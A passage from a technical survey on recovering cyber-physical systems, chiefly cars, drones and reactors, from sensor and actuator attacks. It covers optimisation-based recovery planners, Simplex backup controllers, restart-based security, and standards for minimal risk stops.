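where x is the difference in wheel speed and u the difference in voltage between the two motors. The start is 2.3125 m/s and the deadline is four steps. The safe set runs from −2.75 to 2.75 m/s, which the margin reduces to ±2.7. The target set runs from 0.8 to 1.2 m/s, which the margin reduces to 0.9 to 1.1.

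If the voltage stays constant, applying the equation four times gives

```
x[4] = 1.187 + 0.292 u
```

Any constant voltage between −0.98 and −0.30 volts therefore ends in the reduced target set. At −0.64 volts, the difference falls from 2.31 to 1.90, 1.55, 1.25 and 1.00 m/s. All of these values are safe, so this voltage solves the problem.

Suppose the deadline is only two steps and the motors can apply at most 3 volts in either direction. The best plan applies −3 volts twice and ends at 1.15 m/s. This speed is inside the original target set but outside the reduced one, so the program reports that no recovery exists. The model error in the published test was less than a ten-millionth of a metre per second per step, far below the 0.1 m/s margin, so a smaller margin would have allowed this recovery.

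### From linear programming to the quadratic regulator

When linear inequalities describe both sets, the reach-avoid problem becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The 2020 method described earlier, with 15 successful simulations, solved this program in at most 1.1 ms. For the quadrotor, writing out the constraints took up to 7.5 ms, so most of the delay came from preparing the problem.

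A linear program used in this way may return any solution that meets its constraints. In the worked case, it could hold −0.64 volts throughout, or apply 0 volts for three steps and then −2.03 volts, and both plans end at 1.00 m/s. In one of the published simulations, the program drove the voltage of an electrical circuit to a low value and then brought it back to the target. That recovery was safe, but similar behaviour in a car could cause a needless swerve.

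The 2021 successor replaced the linear program with a linear quadratic regulator, which chooses the plan with the lowest total penalty. In one dimension, the penalty has the form

```
J = sum over all steps of  q (x[k] − x*)² + r u[k]²
```

Here x* is the desired state, and the designer chooses q to weight distance from x* and r to weight control effort. In the worked example, the squared voltages sum to about 1.6 for the steady plan and 4.1 for the late jolt. The steady plan also keeps the vehicle closer to 1 m/s along the way, so both terms are smaller.

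Zhang, Sridhar and colleagues write in *Real-Time Data-Predictive Attack-Recovery for Complex Cyber-Physical Systems* that the regulator produced smoother recoveries and could hold the system in the target set for a while afterwards. They point out two weaknesses it shared with the linear program. Both methods used one linear model for the entire recovery, although most real machines are nonlinear. Both also ignored every sensor after an alarm, even if the attacker had corrupted only one, so the effects of disturbances such as wind accumulated uncorrected.

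### Replanning during the recovery

Zhang, Sridhar and colleagues addressed both weaknesses in 2023 with predictive control, which computes a complete plan, carries out only its first few commands and then plans again.

1. At the alarm, the program reconstructs the range of possible states, using any intact sensors as well as the stored records.
2. It calculates the deadline and adds a period for which the machine must stay in the target set.
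3. It makes a linear model that is accurate near the machine's present state.
4. It finds the plan with the lowest quadratic penalty and carries out the first few commands.
5. While the machine carries them out, the program updates the model with fresh readings from intact sensors and prepares the next plan.

Before the commands go out, a separate check tests for unsafe states using the full nonlinear model. If it finds any, a fail-safe method takes over. The normal controller resumes when recovery ends, so the target set must contain only states from which it can continue safely.

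The first recovery plan isn't ready when the alarm comes. Until it is, the program repeats the last command from the normal controller, which may have calculated it from false data. The program accounts for this command when it predicts where the recovery will start, but the machine still moves further off course. A car drifting sideways at 0.7 m/s drifts another 7 cm if the first plan takes 0.1 s.

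The method was tested in simulations of a chemical reactor, a quadrotor and a ship. The reactor was meant to stay near 300 K, but an attacker lowered the temperature reading by 30 K, and the alarm came one second later. Without recovery, the reactor left its safe temperature range. Predictive control returned it to the target range of 299 to 301 K in time, but the linear program and a virtual sensor feeding the normal controller did not. In the quadrotor test, the attacker falsified the altitude reading by one metre, and the quadratic regulator failed to bring the aircraft to its target altitude.

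The virtual sensor also succeeded when the attacker lowered the reactor's temperature reading by only 25 K, or when the alarm took only half a second. So repaired data and the normal controller can be enough if the attack is mild or the detector is fast. With larger errors or later alarms, only predictive control met the deadline.

These comparisons favour the new method, which received data from intact sensors that the linear program and the regulator didn't receive. The tests therefore don't separate the benefit of better planning from that of extra information. The paper also presents individual recoveries rather than success rates. The simulations ran on a 64-processor server, and predictive control had the second-highest computational overhead of the methods tested. Zhang, Sridhar and colleagues suggest replanning less often on systems that need faster responses.

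They also had to replace the original deadlines of the two older methods, which were often so short that no plan could meet them.

### Sound methods and complete methods

Zhang, Burbano and colleagues describe this problem with two terms from formal verification. A recovery method is sound if every plan it returns is guaranteed to bring the system to the target set within the safety and time limits. It is complete if it always returns a plan. The linear program and the quadratic regulator are sound if their assumptions hold, but they are not complete. A virtual sensor feeding the normal controller always produces a command, so it is complete, but it is not sound.

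Completeness and soundness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that orders full braking after every alarm is complete, even if the car stops in front of a lorry. A program that never returns a plan is sound because it can't return a bad one.

A complete method, which returns a plan after every alarm, can't guarantee that every plan will succeed. Some alarms come when the machine can no longer avoid the unsafe set, so any plan returned then will fail.

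Disturbances without a fixed upper limit have the same effect. If wind gusts follow a normal distribution, a large enough gust can always push a drone out of its target set, so a strictly sound method would have to reject every plan.

### Choosing the plan most likely to succeed

Optimal probabilistic recovery, a 2024 method by Zhang, Burbano and colleagues, maximises the probability of success rather than guaranteeing success. It chooses both the commands and the arrival time, within a limit of K steps.

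The calculation is fast because of a property of linear models with normally distributed noise. The commands move the average predicted state, but they don't change how widely the possible states spread around it. For any given arrival time, the best commands are therefore those that bring the average closest to the centre of the target. The program finds them for each arrival time up to K and compares the probabilities:

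```
P = Φ((b − m) / σ) − Φ((a − m) / σ)
```

Here a and b are the limits of the target set, m is the average predicted state, σ is the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The next table applies this to the turning vehicle with its limit of 3 volts and the original target set of 0.8 to 1.2 m/s. It assumes a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s for the start state and added noise of 0.06 m/s at each step.

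| Arrival step | Best average | Standard deviation | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.68 m/s | 0.073 m/s | 0.0% |
| 2 | 1.15 m/s | 0.086 m/s | 73.1% |
| 3 | 1.00 m/s | 0.095 m/s | 96.6% |
| 4 | 1.00 m/s | 0.100 m/s | 95.4% |
| 5 | 1.00 m/s | 0.104 m/s | 94.6% |

The method chooses three steps because the average has reached the centre by then, and waiting longer only adds noise. If only two steps are available, it returns a plan with a 73% chance of success, whereas the strict method returned no plan. The program carries out only the first command, then recalculates from the new state.

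The following experiments compare the method with a virtual sensor and with the 2021 regulator. The attacker falsified the drone's altitude, the simulated car's motion sensor and the small vehicle's position. The alarm came 1.5 s later in all three tests, and by then both ground vehicles were heading into the opposite lane. The drone had to return to an altitude between 9.8 and 10.2 m, and the ground vehicles had to reach the shoulder.

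| System | Virtual sensor | Quadratic regulator | Probabilistic, no sensors | Probabilistic, intact sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | 0% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Simulated car | 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Small robotic vehicle | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Six linear systems | 55% | 54% | 88% | 96% |

Without sensors, the probabilistic method took on average 1.5 ms per calculation for the drone, 8.8 ms for the simulated car and 0.6 ms for the linear systems. On the small vehicle's own computer, it took 8.3 ms, well within the 100 ms between commands.

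Because the regulator is incomplete, it found no plan for the small vehicle, which stayed in the opposite lane under the attacker's influence. The virtual sensor scored 0% for the drone, but the drone missed the target range by only 22 cm on average, ending 42 cm from the intended altitude. For the small vehicle, the virtual sensor reported arrival too early, and the vehicle stopped in the middle of a lane.

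With intact sensors, the success rate rose to 100% in both cases where it had been 80%. When the researchers added more noise to the drone simulation, success fell without the sensors but stayed at 100% with them. Zhang, Burbano and colleagues describe the number of runs only as "several", so a difference between 80% and 100% may rest on very few trials. The regulator's complete failure on both ground vehicles is harder to attribute to chance.

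After false alarms, the method always brought the drone to its intended height. It brought the linear systems to their targets in 97% of cases, compared with 90% for the other two methods.

Zhang, Burbano and colleagues call their method sound and complete, but they use "sound" in a weaker sense. They prove that the returned plan has the highest probability of reaching the target, not that it will reach it. The optimisation also does not constrain the states along the way, so a plan with a 97% chance of ending on the shoulder could still hit a cyclist on the way. Methods that handle the whole reach-avoid problem with random disturbances exist, but the researchers consider most of them too slow to run during an attack.

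The fast calculation also requires the target set to be a strip, in which a single quantity, or a weighted sum of several, lies between two limits. "On the shoulder" fits this form if it refers only to lateral position, but "stationary on the shoulder" doesn't because it also limits speed. For targets that aren't strips, the method needs a general optimisation program, which may take much longer.

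### Obstacles and mission rules

The linear program can keep a car between two lane lines, since both limits apply at once. It can't directly represent a parked lorry in the middle of the road, because the car may pass on either side and linear constraints can't express "or". A designer can solve one problem for each side and compare the results, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of obstacles. Five obstacles with two ways round each may require solving 32 problems.

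A recovery that avoids a collision can still break the rules of a mission. A drone may have to avoid a no-fly zone, stay above 30 m over a crowd and visit one point before another, and the shortest recovery to a landing site might break all three rules. *SpecGuard* (2024) is a recovery method meant to respect mission rules. A designer also needs to decide which rules matter most, since a damaged or deceived drone may be unable to satisfy them all. For example, staying away from a crowd should take priority over keeping to a delivery schedule.

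### Learned recovery after a crash or stall

Reinforcement learning does most of its computing before the emergency. A program tries many actions in a simulator, receives rewards for good results and adjusts a policy that turns observations into commands. Using the finished policy requires no optimisation, but training alone doesn't guarantee safe commands.

Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026), in *CRRL*, studied a learned driving policy combined with simple recovery rules. The rules take over after any of three events:

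- The car collides with something.
- It leaves the driving lane or is more than 2 m from the road.
- It moves at less than 0.5 km/h for more than 50 steps.

CRRL therefore reacts to the consequences of a failure rather than to a detected attack. In a car with falsified sensors, recovery has to begin before a collision, because its purpose is to prevent one.

Under the rules, the system tries short forward and reverse movements. A Bayesian network, a model that links causes to probable effects, estimates how likely each movement is to cause a collision. In one example, reversing to the left has a 72% probability of a collision and reversing straight has 35%, so the system reverses straight. During training, the policy also receives a reward for low-risk actions while the rules are active.

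The researchers ran 20 simulated episodes per setting. The table gives the average distance the car travelled in one episode.

| Road | Original policy | Original policy with rules | Retrained policy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 36.1 m | 22.3 m | 38.8 m |
| Roundabout | 30.5 m | 33.0 m | 47.7 m |
| T-junction | 16.2 m | 9.5 m | 23.7 m |

The rules made the original policy worse on two of the three roads. After each rescue, the policy repeated the actions that had caused the stall. Retraining reversed this. This matters for attack recovery because every recovery controller eventually has to hand control back, and a normal controller that can't cope with the state it receives may undo the recovery.

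It is less clear that knowledge of causes produced the improvement. Fatima and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may simply have become used to the recovery rules. They didn't test a policy trained with the rules but without the Bayesian network. Using the network to choose movements after training made little difference.

The system performed badly as a safety measure. A recovery counted as successful if the car exceeded 5 km/h within 30 steps, and even by this standard only 63% succeeded on the straight road, 17% at the T-junction and 6% at the roundabout. Collisions per episode rose from 0.85 to about 4 on the straight road and from 0.75 to about 5.3 at the roundabout. Fatima and colleagues say these collision counts are too high for safe deployment.

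### When the attacker controls an actuator

The planning methods for sensor attacks assume that brakes, motors and steering carry out their commands. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (Oliveira, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption for systems, such as production lines, that move between a finite number of states.

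In this model, a supervisor prevents certain events in certain states, such as a factory press closing while a robot arm is inside. The attacker can override that restriction. Some earlier defences block every event they can, which prevents damage but stops production. Others return the line to its starting state, where the attacker can strike again, or assume that somebody shuts the attacker out immediately.

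Oliveira and colleagues instead look for a robust region, a set of states in which the attacker's events are physically impossible. The press might be unable to close once the line has released its hydraulic pressure, while other machines carry on working. A path to that region must meet four conditions:

1. It ends in the robust region.
2. None of its states is unsafe or allows one of the attacker's events.
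3. No chain of events outside the supervisor's control, such as a part arriving on a conveyor, can lead from the path to such a state.
4. If an uncontrolled event diverts the system, another path that meets the same conditions starts from the new state.

This is also a reach-avoid problem, but the states to avoid now include ones that are still harmless but give the attacker another opportunity. The method doesn't require the attack to end, which makes it more realistic than methods that assume immediate isolation. However, each additional vulnerable actuator may shrink the robust region. The model also assumes that the supervisor detects an attack as soon as the forbidden event occurs.

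The conditions are very hard for a car to meet. If an attacker can turn the steering at will, every state in which the car is moving is vulnerable, and the robust region contains only stationary states. The second condition applies from the moment of the alarm, so a moving car fails it before it can brake. Braking may still be the best response, but it has no guarantee. Zhang, Sridhar and colleagues note that a system whose actuators can't carry out the recovery commands needs a redundant actuator. For the car with hijacked steering, a second steering motor that the attacker can't control would help more than a better planning algorithm.

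## Switching to a simpler trusted controller and restarting

The recovery controllers described so far compute a new plan after each alarm. A designer can also prepare a backup controller that is simple enough to verify and let the machine switch to it. In this design, called the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better, although nobody has proved it safe. The backup only has to keep the machine stable. Burbano and colleagues distinguish Simplex from redundancy because its two controllers have different aims and designs, while redundant copies all do the same job.

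### The region the simple controller can hold

Lu and colleagues give the mathematics for a version by Abad and colleagues. The machine follows a linear model, and the simple controller computes its command directly from the state:

```
dx/dt = A x + B u,   u = K x
R = { x : xᵀ P x < 1 }
```

R is the region in which the simple controller can keep the machine indefinitely. It is an ellipse for two state variables and an ellipsoid for more. The designer chooses the matrix P so that V = xᵀPx keeps falling while the simple controller is running.

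In the lane example, let y be the car's sideways distance from the lane centre and v its sideways speed. Suppose the simple controller commands a sideways acceleration of −y − 2v. One suitable P then gives

```
V     = 3.6 y² + 2.4 y v + 1.2 v²
dV/dt = −2.4 (y² + v²)
```

The second line is negative unless the car is already at the centre with no sideways motion, so V never increases. A car inside the ellipse has V below 1 and would have to reach V = 1 to leave, so it stays inside.

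The ellipse must also fit inside the safe set, and the actuators must be able to deliver every command the controller gives within the ellipse. Both conditions hold in this example. The ellipse reaches at most 0.65 m from the centre, inside the 0.85 m of clearance, and the controller commands at most 1.94 m/s², just under the 2 m/s² that the steering can supply.

The machine can switch when a detector raises an alarm. It can also switch whenever the complex controller could soon push it out of R, which requires no attack detector. Suppose the car is 0.15 m off centre and moving outwards at 0.6 m/s, so V is 0.73. If the complex controller steered outwards as hard as possible for another 0.1 s, V would reach 1.36. The backup therefore has to take over now, while the car is still inside the ellipse.

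This rule is cautious. A centred car that starts drifting at 0.7 m/s leaves the ellipse after 0.25 s, although the earlier calculation allowed a detection delay of 0.89 s. R contains only the states that this gentle controller provably handles, and a stronger controller could recover the car from many others. A small R causes unnecessary switches, which is one drawback of keeping the proof simple.

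### Restarting before the attacker can do harm

In Abad and colleagues' design, the simple controller holds the machine steady while the complex one reboots. This works only if the attacker can't reach the simple controller. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) deals with an attacker who may take over the whole computer. Its method repeats a cycle:

1. The computer restarts from a clean copy of its software.
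2. For a short time all external interfaces stay off, so the attacker can't get back in. During this secure execution interval, the safety controller steers the machine and trusted code computes when the next restart must happen.
3. The trusted code sets a separate hardware timer.
4. The interfaces and the normal controller come back on. From this point, the design assumes that the attacker may control everything except the timer.
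5. The timer forces a restart.

*Securing Real-Time Internet-of-Things* (2017) explains that the attacker can't postpone the restart because the timer accepts only one setting per cycle, and only during the secure interval. In its drone example, the attacker turns the aircraft towards an unsafe zone, but the timer restarts the computer before the drone gets there.

The restart time comes from a reachability calculation, which finds every state the machine could reach under any commands. If a restart takes T_r, the trusted code looks for the longest time t that meets two conditions:

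```
every state reachable within t + T_r is safe
every state reachable at the end of t + T_r is in R
```

If the machine is too close to danger for any useful t, the secure interval has to last longer so that the safety controller can move the machine back to safety. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) describes one restart method that calculates both intervals while the machine runs and another that fixes them in advance.

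In the lane example, an attacker who steers as hard as possible from the lane centre pushes the car out of the ellipse in about 0.37 s. The time under possible attack and the restart must together fit within that limit. Even an ideal backup that used the full steering force would allow only 0.65 s, so a computer that takes several seconds to restart can't use this method to steer a car. The method suits a heated tank better. If the tank's temperature is 5 °C below the limit and can rise by at most 0.5 °C per minute, a one-minute restart leaves about nine minutes of normal operation, provided the safety controller can stop the rise at once.

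Some systems restart only after a crash. According to the same timing framework, such a system stays corrupted until it crashes, so malicious code that never crashes the program can remain indefinitely. Scheduled restarts limit the attacker's time but interrupt normal operation even when there is no attack.

A restart removes malicious code from the computer's working memory by overwriting it with the clean copy. It does not fix the flaw that let the attacker in, so the attack can begin again once the interfaces reopen. A restart also cannot stop a spoofed GPS signal, which comes from outside the computer. The readings will still be false afterward, and the restart may erase the trusted checkpoints that the car could have used to estimate its position. Burbano and colleagues found that researchers had studied reboots only for protecting controllers, and that interest had declined partly because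 reboots reduce so few threats.

### Recovery across several computers

Many machines use several connected computers for control. An attacker who takes over one of them can send false messages to the others, possibly a different one to each. Engineers call such arbitrary misbehaviour a Byzantine fault. The traditional defence masks the fault by having enough copies vote on every output, which takes extra hardware and time.

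Chen and colleagues proposed bounded-time recovery for systems that tolerate short outages. It lets some wrong outputs through but limits how long they last. In 2021, *REBOUND* showed how to defend distributed systems this way. In a simulation based on a Volvo XC90's network, an attacked cruise control misbehaved for tens of milliseconds before the system fully recovered.

*GeoShield* (2025) extends the approach to systems spread over several regions. It guarantees that if a fault occurs at time t and no other follows, then by t + D the system has either excluded the faulty computers and links or entered a safe mode. An attacker can capture another computer just before each recovery finishes, so with up to F faults the disruption can last F × D. If the car can tolerate 0.37 s of hostile steering and the attacker can capture three computers in turn, D must be about 0.12 s rather than 0.37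 s.

A captured computer is less useful to the attacker if the same exploit doesn't work on the others. Lu and colleagues describe BFT++, a design with deliberately different replicas. The replicas can arrange memory differently, so malicious code that relies on a particular address fails on most of them. They can also use different processor types, such as x86 and ARM, or receive the same input at different times, so a harmful message doesn't hit all of them at once. The design assumes the attacker can disrupt only one input within a given period.

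Such diversity protects against attacks on the software, but if every replica receives the same false GPS position, they can all process it correctly and still agree on the wrong answer.

### Three recent designs for driving

Recent driving systems add a backup controller to learned software, usually without a proof like the one for the ellipse. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) places a gate between a driving model and the vehicle's controls. A monitor maps the surroundings from camera images, predicts the next 3 s and checks for collisions, missed stop signals and stalling. If at least four of its last five checks show a collision or a missed signal, the gate switches control to a backup that plans a path round fixed obstacles and sets the speed with a car-following rule.

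On 220 simulated routes, Argus raised the success rate of one driving model, UniAD, from 14% to 40% and cut collisions from 10.7 to 4.9 per kilometre. Even with perfect information about the surroundings, there were still 3.9 collisions per kilometre, so better perception alone would not have made it safe. On average, 36% of the monitor's takeovers were unnecessary.

Deciding to switch takes much longer than switching. The gate takes 0.003 ms and the backup 12 ms, but the monitor takes 365 ms per check. UniAD takes 535 ms to produce each path, so four dangerous paths in a row would take about two seconds on the test hardware. A car at 20 m/s travels 43 m in that time.

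*AutoAgent0* (2026) checks every path that a driving model proposes against a separate list of detected objects. If no path passes, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, chooses from 15 manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. The system then generates trajectories for that manoeuvre and checks them too. If none passes, it brakes as a last resort, but braking does not have to pass the check and carries less assurance. The next table shows what each part contributed for one driving model.

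| Protection | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Check paths, brake if none passes | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| The same with better object detection | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| The same with recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The manoeuvres helped the car finish more routes but almost tripled the collisions, because driving round an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. If safety matters most, the system in the third row is better.

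Checking a group of paths took about 80 ms. Choosing a manoeuvre took a median of 4.7 s with Claude Opus 5, the model used in most of the tests. The simulator paused during each request, but a real car at 20 m/s would travel 94 m in 4.7 s. The paper acknowledges that its safety gains therefore don't show that a car would be protected during a real delay that long.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) separates learned from conventional perception. Several learned models normally detect the objects around the car, and a monitor compares their outputs. A second monitor checks for scenes unlike the training data. If it detects one, the car is supposed to switch to a simple program that groups lidar points by fixed rules and treats, for example, a rectangular group as a vehicle.

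The researchers tested each monitor separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one scene, the camera model classified a poster of a car as a truck, while the lidar model detected no vehicle. In the other, a person lay on the road in a posture missing from the training data. Both scenes ended in an emergency stop. The researchers haven't yet tested the automatic switch to the lidar program, which is the central part of the design, and they give no switching times.

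None of the three evaluations included a deliberate attack, and Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude sensor faults. The poster and one *AutoAgent0* scene, in which a wall carries a picture of a road, come close to perception attacks. The driving model alone hit the wall, while the protected version stopped. Each example is a single scene, and nobody designed the pictures to defeat the monitors. The restart method has stronger support against the kind of attack it is designed for, since Burbano and colleagues report a formal proof and physical tests for a version by Abdi and colleagues.

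### When the backup reads the same camera

All these designs depend on the backup not sharing the weakness the attacker exploited. Suppose a car at 20 m/s approaches a stopped lorry 60 m ahead, and a printed patch hides the lorry from the software that interprets the camera images. If the car can brake at 6 m/s², it needs 33 m to stop, so it must start braking within 1.3 s.

If the monitor uses the same object detector, it predicts no collision and never triggers the backup. An alarm from another source wouldn't help much, because the backup would also plan a path through the lorry. Argus is exposed to this problem. Its monitor and backup use a different network from the driving model but the same cameras, and its formal guarantee assumes accurate perception.

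A different network may still help. The chance that both fail is

```
P(both miss) = P(main misses) × P(backup misses, given that main missed)
```

An attack can make both networks miss at once, just as it can with two position sensors. If a patch made to fool the first network also fools the backup half the time, the backup stops only half of the attacks that succeed against the first. Tests on clean images can't show how often both networks will be fooled together, so a designer has to measure this with attacks aimed at both.

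The answer also depends on the attack. The table compares two backups that run on a separate, uncompromised computer.

| Attack | Backup using the same camera | Backup using only lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the main computer | Can work | Can work |
| Patch made for the main network | May work | Can work |
| Interference that blurs every image | Fails | Can work |
| Object shaped to fool camera and lidar | Fails | Fails |

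The blur attacks described earlier give some evidence for the third row. Interfuser's safety controller relies on the same perception as the rest of the system, and Interfuser still scored close to zero when the attack blurred every frame. *AutoAgent0* is better placed than Argus because its object detector compares camera and lidar data, although the model that chooses the manoeuvre receives only front-camera images. The lidar program in the Connected Dependability Cage depends least on the cameras, but the monitor meant to activate it was tested only with camera images.

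Verifying the backup controller doesn't protect it from false sensor data. If a false GPS reading puts the car at the lane centre when it is really 1 m away, the Simplex rule calculates V = 0 and doesn't switch. The true value is 3.6, which is far outside the ellipse. Even if the rule did switch, the verified controller would use the same false reading and hold the car in the wrong place. Lu and colleagues note that the proof assumes intact sensors. For a sensor attack, a backup therefore needs its own source of information, which matters more than simple code.

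### Returning to normal control

The complex controller should get control back only when the machine is well inside R and the cause of the switch is gone. If the lane-keeping car switched back as soon as V fell below the switching limit, a faulty controller could immediately push V above the limit again, and the two controllers might alternate several times a second. Waiting until V is well below the limit, for example below 0.2, prevents this.

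If the sensors are intact and the switches happen on time, repeated switching can't break the Simplex guarantee, because the car never leaves R. But the switching can make the car weave and keep it from making progress. The newer driving designs have no region like R, so each extra switch is another chance for a mistake.

Argus hands control back after 20 consecutive checks without a hazard. In a test on ten routes, UniAD successfully completed 60% with this setting, 40% when Argus required 10 clean checks and 50% when it required 40. Ten percentage points is only one route, so the best number of checks is uncertain. *AutoAgent0* returns control after a manoeuvre as soon as one of the driving model's paths passes the check.

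Both rules check whether the road looks safe now, which works for ordinary hazards, but an attacker can exploit them by pausing the attack. At the simulator's 20 frames per second, 20 clean checks take only one second, while some GPS attacks on drones stayed hidden for 15 to 18 s. After a suspected attack, the waiting time should depend on the detection delay, as it should before an isolated sensor is used again. In the Connected Dependability Cage, a remote operator who has taken over must confirm that the problem is solved before the vehicle regains control. An attacker can't meet that condition just by pausing, but the car has to wait until an operator responds.

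Limiting the number of returns to the main controller would stop an attacker from forcing endless switches. For example, after the third switch in a journey, the car could stay on its backup controller until someone inspects it. If every switch counted, this rule would be useless for *AutoAgent0*, which started a recovery about 20 times per kilometre in its difficult test scenes and would reach the limit after roughly 150 m. The limit should count only switches that coincide with evidence of an attack, which requires an alarm that can distinguish a spoofed sensor from an ordinary obstacle, such as a badly parked van.

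## Safe stops: definitions, manoeuvres and rules

When a car's main controller can no longer be trusted, the car can't drive on its backup indefinitely, so the usual plan is to end the trip. The stopped state is called the minimal risk condition, and the driving that brings the car there is the minimal risk manoeuvre. Engineers developed both terms for ordinary failures, such as a breakdown or a dead sensor, and they need some care when the cause is an attack.

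### The two definitions

The basic definition of a minimal risk condition is in J3016, a document by the engineering society SAE International that also sets out the levels of driving automation. At level 3, a person must take over when the system prompts them. At levels 4 and 5, the system must operate without relying on a person to take over. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) uses J3016's 2018 wording, in which a user or the driving system may bring the vehicle to this condition to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not be completed. In recovery terms, this condition is one possible target set.

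A "minimal risk condition" has to reduce risk, but not necessarily to a minimum. In January 2020, the British standards body BSI defined it as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June it had changed this to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk, and BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) keeps the weaker wording. The newest UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead.

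ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), defines the manoeuvre as the driving system's automated fallback response to reach a minimal risk condition. The standard covers light vehicles at levels 3 to 5, from the start of the manoeuvre to its end. It does not cover how the system detects a failure and decides to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has no agreed way to classify the many possible causes. A manufacturer can therefore follow the standard without deciding whether an attack alarm should start the manoeuvre.

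An emergency stop has a different purpose, such as avoiding a collision when a child runs into the road. The car brakes hard and can then continue its trip. Some robotaxis also have an emergency stop button for passengers. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium does not count a stop made with this button as a minimal risk condition, because the driving system was still working and did not need to fall back.

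A human takeover is a form of fallback under the definition in Standardland's *fallback*, but it leaves the car moving under a person's control. It is also slow, because UN Regulation 157 gives an unresponsive driver at least 10 seconds before the car has to begin stopping by itself. In that time, a car travelling at 20 m/s and pointing 2 degrees off its lane would move 7 m sideways.

J3016 has a separate term, failure mitigation strategy, for what the vehicle does when its driving system cannot function. The consortium puts a detected attack with no known countermeasure in this category and recommends that the car stop in its path. If several redundant sensors contradict each other, it also recommends a controlled stop but calls the result a minimal risk condition. A spoofed sensor could fit either case, depending on whether the software detects the attack or only the conflict between sensors.

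The response to an attack should depend on what still works. The consortium justifies the first classification by saying that an attack incapacitates the driving system. This is too sweeping, because drones in the DeLorean experiments could often finish a mission using their uncorrupted sensors.

### Does a stop in a live lane count?

A car stopped on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights on has clearly reached a minimal risk condition, but under J3016 it is unclear whether a car stopped in a live lane has. J3016 allows the condition to vary with the failure, the operational design domain (the conditions the system is designed for) and the situation on the road. Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith examined the problem in 2022 for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. He found that people use "minimal risk condition" in two senses, and he proposed a name for each.

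The attainable condition is the best state the car can reach given all its present limits, including those of the driving system. The expected condition is the best state it could reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the two are the same, because no driver could get the car to the shoulder. They differ if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors. The car may then have to stop in its lane because it can't detect that the path to the shoulder is clear, even though the wheels still turn. Smith would call this stop a failure of the driving system, even if it was the best the system could do.

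His argument for separating the two runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can attain.
2. A system designed to stop only in its current lane then reaches the condition every time it stops.
3. J3016 assigns a system to level 4 if it is expected to reach the condition without human help.
4. Every system that reliably stops is therefore at level 4, and level 3 no longer exists.

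The argument is convincing, since J3016 clearly intends level 3 to exist. Smith admits that his remedy has a drawback, because it requires a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle. It is unclear, for example, which side a brake actuator belongs on.

A sensor attack resembles the deer strike. The car is mechanically sound and the road is open, so the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder. This holds even for a GPS jammer beside the road. The jammer could be considered part of the driving environment, like the blizzard in another of Smith's examples, but the blizzard blocks the road for human drivers too, while a jammer doesn't stop a person from steering to the shoulder. On that test, an attack on sensors never lowers what the public may expect of the car. The scheme is less helpful for an attack on the brakes, where the answer depends on the disputed line.

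Later texts mostly use the attainable sense without saying so. For BSI, the form of the condition depends on where the vehicle operates and why it has to stop. In its examples, a car with a minor sensor fault pulls onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar halts at once. In the ISO standard, the two simplest manoeuvres end in a traffic lane. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises draft guidance for the new UN rules, the rules specify when a car must reach the condition but not where it must end up. The guidance lists stopping in the lane, on the shoulder and in the nearest parking space as possible end states, with the choice expected to depend on the system's capabilities.

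SAE pointed out in an April 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that manufacturers must report a failure to reach the condition but not a stop in an unsafe place, because the UN rules don't define an unsafe place. The rules do avoid the problem with levels, because they sort driving features by whether they need a person as a fallback. But they have no equivalent of Smith's minimum requirement that the car leave the active lane unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it.

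Smith also wanted a ranking of stopping places, from a live lane up to a car park or a hospital entrance. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* likewise argues for hierarchies of conditions for different degrees of damage. A ranking would suit attack recovery well, because the car could aim for the best place it could still reach with its trusted sensors.

### Three ways to stop and what each needs

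In a straight stop, which ISO calls type 1, the car brakes without following the lane. In an in-lane stop, type 2, it also steers to stay in its lane as it brakes. A shoulder stop takes the car out of traffic. Each stop needs more information than the one before, so an attack can rule out the better stops and leave the cruder ones. The following table assumes that a separate, uncompromised computer can carry out the manoeuvre.

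| Manoeuvre | What it needs | Can survive | Lost if the attacker corrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes and wheels that stay straight | False GPS, camera or lidar data | Brakes or steering |
| In-lane stop | Also working steering and the car's true position in the lane | False GPS, if a camera or lidar still finds the lines | Every source of lane position |
| Shoulder stop | Also a view of the shoulder and of traffic beside and behind | False GPS, if the car can see the shoulder | The view to the side or rear |

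A straight stop works only if the car is already pointing along a nearly straight road. From 20 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² takes 5 s and 50 m. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, a car that continues straight for 50 m ends up 2.5 m from its original path. Staying within the 0.85 m of clearance in the lane example would require a radius of almost 1.5 km. The car can make a straight stop without a view of the road ahead, but the stop is much safer with one. For example, if radar detects a stationary lorry 40 m away, the car can brake at more than 5 m/s² to avoid hitting it.

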